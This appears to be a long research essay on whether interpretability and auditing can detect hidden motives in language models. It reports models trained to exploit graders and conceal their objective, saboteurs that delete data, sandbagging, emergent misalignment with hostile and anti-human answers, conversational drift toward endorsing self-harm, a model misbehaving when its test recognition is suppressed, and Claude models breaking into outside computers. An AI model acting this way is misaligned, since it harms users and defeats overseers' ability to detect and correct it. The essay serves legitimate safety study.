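In April 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set an ambitious goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, much as a medical scan can reveal a disease the patient hasn't noticed. Researchers could meet this goal without explaining every neuron, but they would need to know how often their methods miss a problem.

Nanda argued the following month that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. Researchers would learn something important if they found a mechanism for deception, but they cannot prove that a model has none, because it may be in a part they have not explained or they may have failed to recognise it. He wants interpretability to be one layer of defence alongside tests of behaviour and monitoring of models in use.

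The earlier example with invented numbers shows what such a layer could add. Reviewers were 94.7 per cent confident after clean tests. Suppose they can also search 65 per cent of the model's computation, would recognise a bad motive anywhere in that part, and think a bad motive is equally likely to be anywhere in the computation. A clean search then raises their confidence to about 98.1 per cent. That is a real gain, but the assumptions are generous, especially if training has pushed the motive into the part that reviewers cannot read.

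In late 2025, Google DeepMind's team said that instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, it would start from specific safety problems, measure progress on tasks that resemble them, and use the simplest method that works. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the more ambitious aim, arguing that people who understand a mechanism have a better chance of foreseeing where it will fail. Li and colleagues' results on bracket models partly support him, because inspection was a better predictor than the training settings when the models were unlike earlier ones.

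Some critics doubt that either approach deserves so much attention. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a French AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that auditing a model for deception by inspecting its internals was out of reach, and that other ways to prevent deception were more promising. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that large models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that nobody should expect an explanation of one to be short enough for a person to grasp. They prefer to study broad patterns of activity across a network and how these relate to its behaviour. Cammarata's essay is a partial answer to them, since it suggests that the small parts are more orderly than people thought, though that does not make an explanation of the whole model short.

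Neurons have helped with a few practical questions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. The models did worse on questions about it, so a reviewer who relied on their answers would have thought the knowledge was gone, but most of the training methods appeared to have hidden it instead of removing it.

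In that case the researchers knew which knowledge to look for. A reviewer searching for an unknown motive lacks that help, and cannot tell from a clean result alone whether the model is safe or the search failed. To measure how often searches fail, researchers need models that have deliberately been given bad motives.

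## Tests in which researchers look for a planted motive

In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden motive into a model, and a second team that does not know the motive tries to find it. The first team knows the motive, so it can check whether the second team's answer is right. This is the closest any experiment comes to testing the claim that reviewers can read an AI's motives.

A game also assumes some premises of the trust argument without testing them. The second team studies the same model that the first team trained, and the model does not change after the review. The game therefore mostly tests whether reviewers understand what they see and recognise a bad motive. Even if the reviewers win, the premises about later changes and new surroundings still need support.

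### A model trained to exploit its grader

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known of these tests in 2025. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human judges. Reward models have flaws and can give high scores to answers people would not want. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit such flaws and to hide that it was doing so.

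*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Marks and colleagues trained their model and repeats most of that training on Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. Marks and colleagues first trained their model on specially written documents about 52 scoring flaws, such as high scores for needless decimal places or for film recommendations in unrelated answers. They then fine-tuned it on example answers and used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, until it exploited the flaws and hid its objective.

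Both teams left five flaws out of the later training. The replica exploited those five as well, although it had only read about them. A model that pursued high scores would have a reason to do this, unlike one that had learned a list of separate habits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams in the original game found the objective. That is encouraging, but with so few teams, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 19 and 99 per cent.

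Inspecting the model's internals contributed to this success. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams identified the objective by examining which features of a sparse autoencoder were active. But the autoencoder's training data had included the documents about the flaws. Reviewers who don't know what they are looking for would not have a tool so well suited to finding it.

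Questioning also produced clues when auditors did not use the normal chat format. When they had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, 1.2 per cent of samples revealed something about reward-model flaws. The figure rose to 11.4 per cent when they had it continue a text about an assistant's strange behaviour. At that rate, 50 samples would almost certainly contain a clue, though someone would still have to notice it. Both techniques failed almost completely on the replica, which had the same objective but was trained differently, so the value of questioning can depend on how researchers trained the model.

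Using an autoencoder trained on the ordinary Llama model, the researchers found a feature in the replica that fired where the replica exploited a flaw, whether it was recommending a film or adding decimals. In the ordinary model, this feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who relied on its usual meaning could easily have missed it. The researchers already knew the objective when they found the feature, and they were unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't know it.

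### Replaying the game with AI auditors

People can play a particular game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI auditors can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that could chat with the model from the original game, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the planted objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and often failed because it stuck to an early idea. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent.

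If ten investigators worked independently and each had a 13 per cent chance of finding the objective, at least one would find it about 75 per cent of the time. But the others might all name something else, and a reviewer who didn't know the objective would have to decide which report to believe.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to winning the game. But the training data included documents that explicitly described the flaws, and developers may have no such documents about a motive that arises by accident. The researchers had also used this game while developing the investigator, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

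### Which tools helped most

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built a much larger test, AuditBench, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 and 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was withholding information from users who might harm animals. Half the models learned their behaviour from chats that demonstrated it, and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using a weaker method for half of each group and a stronger one for the rest.

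The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every attempt with ten guesses. The researchers counted an attempt as a success if any of the ten was right. All the tools came on top of ordinary chat:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
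| Writing the user's messages, with the same kind of help | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose first words the auditor supplies, with the same kind of help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The first three tools in the table, all black-box methods, did best. The five white-box tools helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On those models, white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average, while the best black-box tool reached 86.6 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the investigator did slightly worse with white-box tools than with chat alone.

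White-box tools can make an investigation worse because they give the investigator more to misread. When researchers added a pattern to models' activations to make them more honest, the models often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on those false leads. Another model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the test answers into its code. An autoencoder correctly showed features for the format of such problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

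Inspection sometimes helped. One model spoke sceptically about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with an autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Two of the black-box tools did slightly better, succeeding 15 times. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped to find this behaviour, but having the model write the user's messages revealed it in 15 of 16 attempts.

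These figures depend on the investigator's skill as well as on the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable investigators may make better use of the same evidence. Some of the black-box success may also come from how the researchers planted the behaviours. Getting a model to continue raw text worked especially well on models that had learned the behaviours from documents, which are also raw text.

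*Pando* (2026) tries to separate what inspection adds from what auditors could learn by asking. Its models use a hidden rule to make decisions, such as whether to buy a car, and auditors have to predict new decisions. Some models explain their decisions truthfully, some misleadingly and some not at all. When the explanations were truthful, black-box questioning did at least as well as every white-box method. When they were missing or misleading, methods that calculate how strongly a decision depends on each input improved the predictions. The second case is more relevant to safety, since a model with a concealed motive would not explain it truthfully.

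### Games with innocent models

Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, and the investigator was told to find it. A reviewer of a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, or when to stop looking. The investigator also had to make ten guesses however weak its evidence, so the results cannot show how often it would report a planted behaviour in a model that had none.

False alarms matter a great deal when most models are safe. In the example with invented numbers, the chance of a bad motive was still 5.3 per cent after clean tests. Suppose an auditor detects 58 per cent of bad motives, the best rate in AuditBench. If it also flags 10 per cent of systems without one, a flag raises the chance of a bad motive to about 24 per cent. If it flags half of them, the chance rises only to about 6 per cent, so reviewers learn almost nothing from the flag.

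In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested three models that they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic and two that they had not. The saboteurs sometimes deleted data or broke code, but the researchers had not trained them to hide this from an audit. Petri ran about 2,100 test conversations, and Samuel Bowman, who does similar reviews before Anthropic releases a model, had two hours to study the results.

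Bowman classified all five models correctly from their behaviour alone. He put the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for the guilty models and below 50 per cent for the innocent ones. But five models are too few to establish error rates. An auditor who wrongly accused 78 per cent of innocent models would still clear both of two innocent models about 5 per cent of the time.

Petri's report flagged only one of the three saboteurs. Its records of individual conversations almost always noted the sabotage by the other two, but this evidence was lost when the program summarised and averaged thousands of conversations. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. If people relied on AI systems to read and summarise millions of neuron labels, a correct label for a dangerous neuron might similarly be left out of the summary.

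*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also included innocent models, and auditors with only black-box access could not identify the models that underperformed on purpose. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) applies the design to models that predict patients' outcomes, with three flawed copies for every clean model. An auditor who accused every model in that test would be right three times out of four. Bad motives are presumably much rarer among real models, so auditors need tests with many more innocent models than guilty ones.

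### Whether planted motives resemble natural ones

Researchers usually plant a motive by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which may leave unusually clear traces. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* subtracts the original model's weights from those of AuditBench's models and keeps only the strongest pattern in the difference. This isolates the planted behaviour, so the behaviour must come from a small part of the change that fine-tuning made to the weights. A motive that formed gradually during the main training might be more spread out, and reviewers might not be able to compare the model with an otherwise identical one that lacks the motive.

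Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting matters. They gave small models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that all versions would show it about equally often. If auditors could find a quirk in one version but not another, a difference in frequency was therefore unlikely to be the reason.

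An auditor using activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time on average. The rate was only 10.8 per cent for models that the researchers made by repeating one stage of the original training with the quirk worked into its data, which is closer to how a quirk might arise by accident. The researchers also trained new models on the answers of models that already had a quirk. For these, the rate averaged 16.3 per cent and was as low as 5.6 per cent for one group.

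In the invented example, suppose the auditor never reports a bad motive in a system that has none. If it detects 41.1 per cent of bad motives, a clean result raises confidence that the system is safe from 94.7 to about 96.8 per cent. If it detects 5.6 per cent, confidence rises only to about 95.0 per cent. Safety reviewers who took the higher rate from a game with crudely planted motives could be much too reassured by a clean result on a real model.

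Mixing unrelated examples into the training data, which also makes it more like ordinary training, lowered the oracles' success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. These experiments therefore do not show that realistic training always makes a motive harder to read. The models had only about a billion weights each, and a network might represent a plan to deceive people differently from a fondness for submarines.

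Planted motives could also be harder to find than natural ones, because researchers often train their models to resist questioning, and a motive that arose by accident might come with no such training. In AuditBench, investigators succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time, averaged over all tools, on the easiest group of models, but only 22.2 per cent of the time on the group trained on chats and given the stronger training against confessing.

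Fine-tuning can also cause unrelated faults that hide the planted one. In the sabotage game, even the innocent models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released Claude models, which is partly why Petri's averages did not expose two of the saboteurs. Treutlein and colleagues note that all three would have been easy to spot if the innocent models had behaved as well as the released ones.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found more direct evidence that crude planting can hinder inspection. They examined 19 of the models with harmless quirks using the logit lens, which translates activations partway through a network into words. The method revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge and conversational ability. A planted motive may therefore be harder to read in a model that fine-tuning has damaged.

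Wang and colleagues planted medical biases in 163 models, such as a tendency to recommend lower doses for Asian patients. White-box tools helped an AI auditor find the racial bias, but pushing the activations towards honesty made the auditor worse at finding an age bias. Among models with the racial bias, the internals gave more evidence of it in those that had kept more of their medical skill, but for a gender bias, they gave less evidence in models that had kept more of their conversational ability. So the damage done by crudely planting a motive does not consistently make the motive easier or harder to find.

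Researchers can avoid the problem by testing tools on behaviour that nobody planted, as *Would this change your answer?* does. The paper says it is unclear whether tools that help in auditing games also help with natural behaviour. But tests on unplanted behaviour cannot cover a motive that would appear only when a model had a real chance to escape human control, the difficulty Carlsmith described.

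## How motives change after the inspection

In an auditing game, reviewers examine the exact model that another team trained. Real systems usually change after review, so even a correct report on a system's motive can go out of date.

A language model's output depends on its weights and on the text it receives. Further training changes the weights, often only slightly, and usually leaves the network's design unchanged. A long conversation doesn't change the weights, but the activations keep changing because each reply depends on everything written so far. Stored memory extends this across conversations, because software adds notes from old conversations to new ones. New tools or surroundings change the effects of the model's words, even when the weights and the words stay the same, for example when a program starts to carry out commands that a person used to read first.

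Fixed weights determine only how a model responds to each input. Suppose one unit in a network pushes the model towards flattery with a strength of ReLU(c − 5), where c is the number of personal confidences the user has shared. The unit outputs 0 in every conversation with five confidences or fewer, and 3 in a conversation with eight. A reviewer who tested only conversations too short to include six confidences would never see it switch on.

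### Training on insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained an unlabelled security flaw. As they expected, the model learned to write insecure code, but it also became hostile on unrelated subjects. When they asked for its wish, it answered that it wished to kill humans who were dangerous to it. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

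Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the model gave clearly misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9 per cent on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The lower figure is fairer because, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Betley's team picked the eight questions behind the higher figure after seeing the answers, which they found interesting.

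Betley called the discovery "a totally accidental finding". His team asked the model to rate its own alignment with human values, and investigated when it gave itself 40 out of 100. Before publishing, they asked AI safety researchers how surprising they would find various possible results. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the researchers rated the actual results "highly surprising", especially the praise for Hitler and the anti-human statements.

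A rating of surprise is weaker evidence than a forecast written down in advance. But the researchers had not foreseen the result either, even though they had every training example and full access to one of the models they tested, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, whose weights anyone can download.

Whether the motive changed depended on small differences in the training data. A model trained on secure code for the same requests showed no misalignment, and neither did one trained on the same insecure answers when the users had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. A reviewer who read only the answers could not have told this teaching dataset from the harmful one.

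Betley's team also trained models to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the request. These models were hostile when the trigger was present and behaved normally otherwise. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, produced similar behaviour by training on 500 malicious examples with a trigger and 500 harmless ones without one. Someone who tested such a model without knowing the trigger would probably conclude that the training had not changed it.

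### How widely the result holds

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect with other kinds of data in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and each dataset made it broadly misaligned. Giving high scores to wrong answers in reinforcement learning had the same effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured how often models trained on bad advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The rates were 26.8 per cent for medical advice, 34.5 per cent for financial advice and 27.3 per cent for sports advice.

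But this effect does not appear in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion weights. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training a little. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the open models did in both training runs, and those two each had more than 200 billion weights.

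Size cannot be the whole explanation, because *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) lists Qwen2.5-Coder, with 32 billion weights, among the models Betley's team found most affected. The kind of data and the way researchers measure the result also matter. Su and colleagues found almost no misalignment in two smaller models they trained on incorrect advice, but a great deal when they wrote the training answers in the voice of a malicious character. Quanta Magazine reports that other researchers' models gave malicious answers 40 per cent of the time after training on bad advice.

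In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) explain that reported rates of misalignment depend heavily on the questions, the AI judge that scores the answers, and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. A developer who correctly predicted the overall rate might still not know whether to expect deception or reckless advice.

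### What the internals showed afterwards

Also in 2025, researchers working with Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which measure character traits in a model's activations. To build one for "evil", they have a model answer questions when told to be evil, and again when told to be kind. They average the activations for each set of answers and subtract the kind average from the evil one. If a network had only two activations, and the averages were (3, 1) for evil answers and (1, 2) for kind ones, the vector would be (2, −1). An answer whose activations lie further in that direction is likely to express more of the trait.

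After fine-tuning, researchers can use a trait's vector to measure how far the trait has shifted. They can also forecast shifts before training by running the unmodified model on the training set and measuring how strongly the text activates each vector. This forecast covers only traits that someone has thought to measure.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight persona vectors to compare two sets of documents that taught a model the same seven false facts in different ways. Only the vector for sycophancy, or excessive eagerness to please, separated the two sets on every fact. The vectors for evil and callousness each pointed the opposite way on three facts. According to the paper, the method cannot flag a dataset whose harm nobody anticipates. Betley's discovery was such a case, although a developer today would know to check for general malice.

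Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of emergent misalignment without choosing a trait in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most. They then added each feature to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misbehaviour. The feature that did so most effectively normally fired on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

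This is good evidence about the cause, but it explains the misbehaviour only after it had appeared. Wang and colleagues already knew that the models misbehaved, and had a set of questions that brought the behaviour out. They acknowledge that this made the task easier than searching for an unknown fault.

The feature also gave some early warning of what more bad training data would do. When only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, it was already clearly more active, while the models still scored 0 per cent on the misalignment test. The models began to fail the test when the share of bad examples reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The higher activity at 5 per cent did not necessarily mean that those models were dangerous. The feature, though found for a different fault, also rose in a model trained to cheat on programming problems, which passed the main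 test but was more deceptive on others.

### A dispute over the cause

Wang and colleagues think that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the malicious ones. If so, a reviewer should expect bad behaviour on many subjects at once. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the behaviour spreads from the training data to similar prompts and fades as prompts become less similar.

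To test their view, they ran each model on its fine-tuning data before training it, and averaged the activations. They measured how far each of 822 other prompts lay from that average. After fine-tuning, the models tended to give more malicious answers to the closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that every closer prompt got a worse answer. The correlation was only −0.07 before fine-tuning, so the closer prompts had not simply been more provocative.

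The correlation of −0.73 makes the method look better at forecasting than it is, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and chose which layer to report after seeing which worked best. The correlation did appear across many layers, though, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores after it. These measurements predict where a model will misbehave if the training corrupts it, but not whether the training will corrupt it.

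Li and colleagues also found that the activation direction linked to misalignment was similar for models trained on medical and financial advice, but not for models trained on insecure code. When they removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, the model became more misaligned. These results are a problem for the idea that monitoring could catch misalignment everywhere by looking for one malicious character. They do not directly refute Wang and colleagues, who used a different method on a different model and found their feature active after training on both code and advice.

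### Forecasts before training, and from behaviour

Developers would like to know how a dataset will change a model before they train it. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) tests a method for predicting this on datasets with hidden effects that keyword searches missed entirely. For one dataset, it predicted that a model would show the new behaviour 23.2 per cent of the time. After training, the model showed it 63.4 per cent of the time. The forecast would have stopped a careful developer from using the data, but it greatly understated the effect.

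*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) introduces a standard test for forecasting methods, using fine-tuning sets of 1,000 examples. Removing data that the forecasts flagged often reduced misalignment on multiple-choice questions, but it was unclear whether it improved the models' behaviour. The paper concludes that forecasts are not yet reliable enough to guide the choice of training data.

Developers can get useful predictions without looking inside the model if they are willing to train it and test it on familiar questions. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject and measured how often the behaviour appeared in others. For each pair of subjects, the two rates fell close to a straight line after a transformation called the probit, which converts a percentage into a position on a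 standard bell curve:

probit(rate on the new subject) ≈ a + b × probit(rate on the training subject)

With invented values of a = −0.5 and b = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50 per cent of medical questions would also give them to about 31 per cent of home-repair questions. If the medical rate were 90 per cent, the home-repair rate would be about 61 per cent.

Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line on four models and used it to predict the behaviour of the fifth. The predictions typically accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in unsafe behaviour and 94 per cent of the variation in sycophancy. The method can forecast behaviour on subjects missing from the training data, but only after someone has measured the line for each pair of subjects. One model also had a slope of 0.16 for one pair, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

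Knowing a little about the network's structure gave the researchers some control over how far behaviour spread. Unsafe behaviour spread less to other subjects when they updated only the last three layers than when they updated only the first three, but sycophancy spread almost completely in both cases.

### Drift within a conversation

A model can pick up bad behaviour without further training. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers put examples of bad answers in the prompt and left the weights unchanged. Models gave misaligned answers to other questions between 2 and 17 per cent of the time when the examples were about medicine or security, but never when the examples were insecure code.

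Ordinary conversation can have a similar effect. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Anthropic, studied three open models with 27 to 70 billion weights. They had each model play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and averaged its activations for each role. They then subtracted the average over all the roles from the model's average in its usual character. This gave them a direction in the activations, the assistant axis, which measures how close a model is to its normal character.

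Other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models being tested stayed close to their normal character when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation, a simulated user in distress became attached to Llama 3.3. The model's first few replies were cautious, and a reviewer who had read only those would have approved of them, but by the end the model endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

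The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. So the models seem to respond mostly to what the user has just written, and conversations drift because the messages escalate. A few practical questions could bring a model back. Such drift is easier to anticipate than a slow change hidden in the network would be, but a reviewer still has to know what users will write.

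Lu and colleagues also tested whether the axis could predict harm one turn ahead. They measured a model's position on the axis after an opening exchange and then sent it a harmful request. The position only weakly predicted how often the model complied, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52, which accounts for about 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. A model playing an angel is about as far from its normal character as one playing a demon, but the demon complies more often. Replies near the normal end of the axis rarely led to harm, so the measurement is better at identifying safe conversations than harmful ones.

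A developer can correct a model as it runs by "activation capping", which keeps the model's reading on the axis from falling below a set minimum. If the minimum is 5 and the reading falls to 3, the software adds 2 units along the axis. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent when prompts used role-play to get around safety training, and it did not lower scores on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues chose the best setting after trying many on the same prompts and tests, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. They also used simulated users, and none of the models was among the most capable.

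### New tools and surroundings

The warehouse robot's rules stayed the same when someone left its beacon on a forklift, but its parcels went somewhere else. Tools can likewise change the effects of a language model's output without changing the model. Suppose a model suggests 1,000 commands a day, one in 10,000 is harmful, and a person who reads them all catches 99 per cent of the harmful ones. A harmful command gets through about once in 1,000 days. If the company lets a program run the commands without a reader, one gets through about every ten days, even though the model's weights and suggestions haven't changed.

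Tools also return new text, such as search results, error messages and replies from strangers, which becomes part of the model's input. An inspection before release can't cover text that doesn't exist yet. It might still support a general claim, such as that the model treats instructions in a web page as information and doesn't obey them. But the reviewer would need evidence that the claim holds for pages unlike any in the tests.

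### The case for studying training history

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that a model is a snapshot of a process, and that a science of AI has to explain why training produced a behaviour as well as how the finished network carries it out. Such a science would let developers predict the results of training, then step in when it goes wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces the properties they want.

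One example is a set of neurons in image classifiers that each responded to a single category of object. These neurons seemed ideal for a reviewer to interpret, but they harmed the networks' performance. Later work explained them as leftovers from early in training. Someone who had only the finished network could easily have mistaken them for its main mechanism. The bracket models that judged new strings by their first bracket may have been a similar case.

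A model's training history can also show when a fault appears. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models every few training steps. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40 but showed no significant misalignment, which then developed quickly. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, developers could have avoided it by stopping early and still kept at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned. The researchers found this by testing each copy's behaviour, without inspecting its internals.

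Reading the internals of earlier copies is harder. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) built persona vectors from copies of a model saved during its original training and added them to a later version. The humour vector from the end of training had a detectable effect, but those from the first 84 billion tokens did not. The early model may have had no usable representation of humour, or it may have had one in a form that the later version no longer used.

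Two networks with identical weights and designs give the same outputs for the same inputs, however they came to have those weights. In principle, then, a complete analysis of a frozen model's weights would fully explain its behaviour without its history, so the argument goes too far if it claims that nobody can understand a model without its history. But nobody has a complete analysis of any large model, and people can use a model's history to choose between explanations that fit the finished network equally well.

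### Systems that rewrite themselves

An older worry is about AI that changes its own code or trains its successor. Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted an AI to be able to make a million changes to itself without a catastrophe. If each change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 63 per cent. Reducing that to 1 per cent would require each change to be about 100 times less likely to cause a catastrophe.

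There is reason to hope that an AI would keep the motive it had when it was inspected. If it pursues some outcome and understands what it is doing, it should avoid coming to pursue something else, since that would make the outcome less likely. A reviewer who had correctly identified a good motive could therefore expect the system to protect it.

But an AI may want to keep a motive without knowing how. An AI that trains its successor has to predict what the training will do, and Betley's team failed to predict the effect of training on a few thousand examples of code. The data may also look unrelated to the behaviour it produces. Mukherjee and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model passed on a behaviour to another through sequences of numbers. An AI with a slight fault could pass it on in the same way, and a person who checked the data would see only numbers.

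Proof gives an AI only limited assurance about its successor. An AI might hand over only to a successor whose reasoning it can prove to be sound. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system strong enough to include arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the AI could not give this proof even for a successor that reasons by exactly the same rules. It could still prove narrower things about the successor.

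### Inspecting again after each change

Changes to a system can introduce bad motives after an inspection, so the inspection should be repeated whenever the system changes. Suppose a developer updates a model 12 times a year, and each update has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a bad motive. If nobody inspects the model again, the chance that it has acquired one by the end of the year is about 11.4 per cent.

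If an inspection after every update catches half of all bad motives and always misses the other half, the chance falls to about 5.8 per cent. If each inspection instead has a fresh 50 per cent chance of catching any motive still present, it falls to about 1 per cent. So it matters a great deal whether later inspections use different methods, because a repeated method may keep missing the same motives. Retraining a model until it passes may only hide a bad motive better, as Carlsmith warned.

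Repeated inspection does little about changes that happen between updates. A conversation can drift within 15 turns, and a customer can connect a new tool without telling the developer. These changes call for monitoring while the system runs, such as measuring the model's position along the assistant axis or checking each action before it takes effect. The developer also has to review the whole system again, including its stored notes and tools, when any part changes.

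An inspection can also be too slow for a system that changes quickly. Bowman had two hours to study the test results for the five models in the sabotage game. A system that rewrote itself once a minute would change 120 times in that period, so his verdict would apply to a version that no longer existed.

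## What inspection showed and missed in models released in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic inspects the internals of its Claude language models before release and describes the results in system cards, the documents developers publish about a new model and its tests. In 2026 the company discovered that several Claude models had broken into other organisations' computers during misconfigured tests. People can therefore compare the inspection results with what the models did.

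### The first review of this kind

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from September 2025, describes what the company believed was the first white-box audit of a leading language model before release. During safety tests, the model often said that the situation looked like a test, and models rarely do anything harmful after saying so. Anthropic's researchers worried that the model might also recognise tests without saying so, and behave well partly for that reason.

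Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one of the model's middle layers. They compared the features active in an earlier copy, saved during the later stages of training, with those active in the finished model. Several of the ten features whose activity rose most on tests of misconduct represented fake or fictional material. One of them fired on false statements and made words such as "fake" and "suspicious" more likely.

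The researchers also exaggerated the differences between the new model and older ones. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and they replaced each score with:

new score + α × (new score − old score)

If a token scored 1 in the old model and 2 in the new one, setting α to 1 raises its score to 3. Statements that the model was facing a test appeared more often, and earlier, in the exaggerated model's answers. In one scenario, only the exaggerated model's answer included such a statement, which suggests that the ordinary model had a slight tendency to make one that its answer did not show.

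The researchers suppressed 14 activation patterns linked to recognising tests, one at a time, to find out whether that recognition affected the model's conduct. They used 100 prompts that tempted the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Without suppression, the model called the situation a test more than 80 per cent of the time and never misbehaved. With a pattern suppressed, it usually misbehaved in 5 per cent of cases or fewer, and in 8 to 9 per cent at most. Suppressing ten random features never led to misbehaviour, so disturbing the network was probably not the only cause.

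In one scenario, the unmodified model refused to delete the files and did not mention a test. With one pattern suppressed, the model did its routine work and then deleted them. A reviewer who discarded every answer that mentioned a test would still have counted the refusal as good behaviour.

The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved on about 11 per cent of the same prompts, which Anthropic found somewhat reassuring. But the new model's nine failures in 100 are consistent with a true rate of about 5 to 16 per cent, so this comparison cannot show that it was any better than Sonnet 4 once it stopped recognising tests. A different set of 50 prompts, about sabotaging research, gives stronger evidence of improvement. On those prompts, suppressing the new model's recognition of tests raised its misconduct to only a few per cent, compared with over 40 per cent for Sonnet 4.

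This experiment estimates what the model would do in a situation it believed was real, so it is a kind of forecast. Black-box tests could not have provided this estimate if the model kept recognising them as tests. But nobody has checked the estimate against real temptations, and Anthropic could not rule out that some of the patterns mixed test recognition with ethical restraint. The researchers found no features for deception among those that changed most in training, but warned that this was not conclusive.

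### What later reviews found

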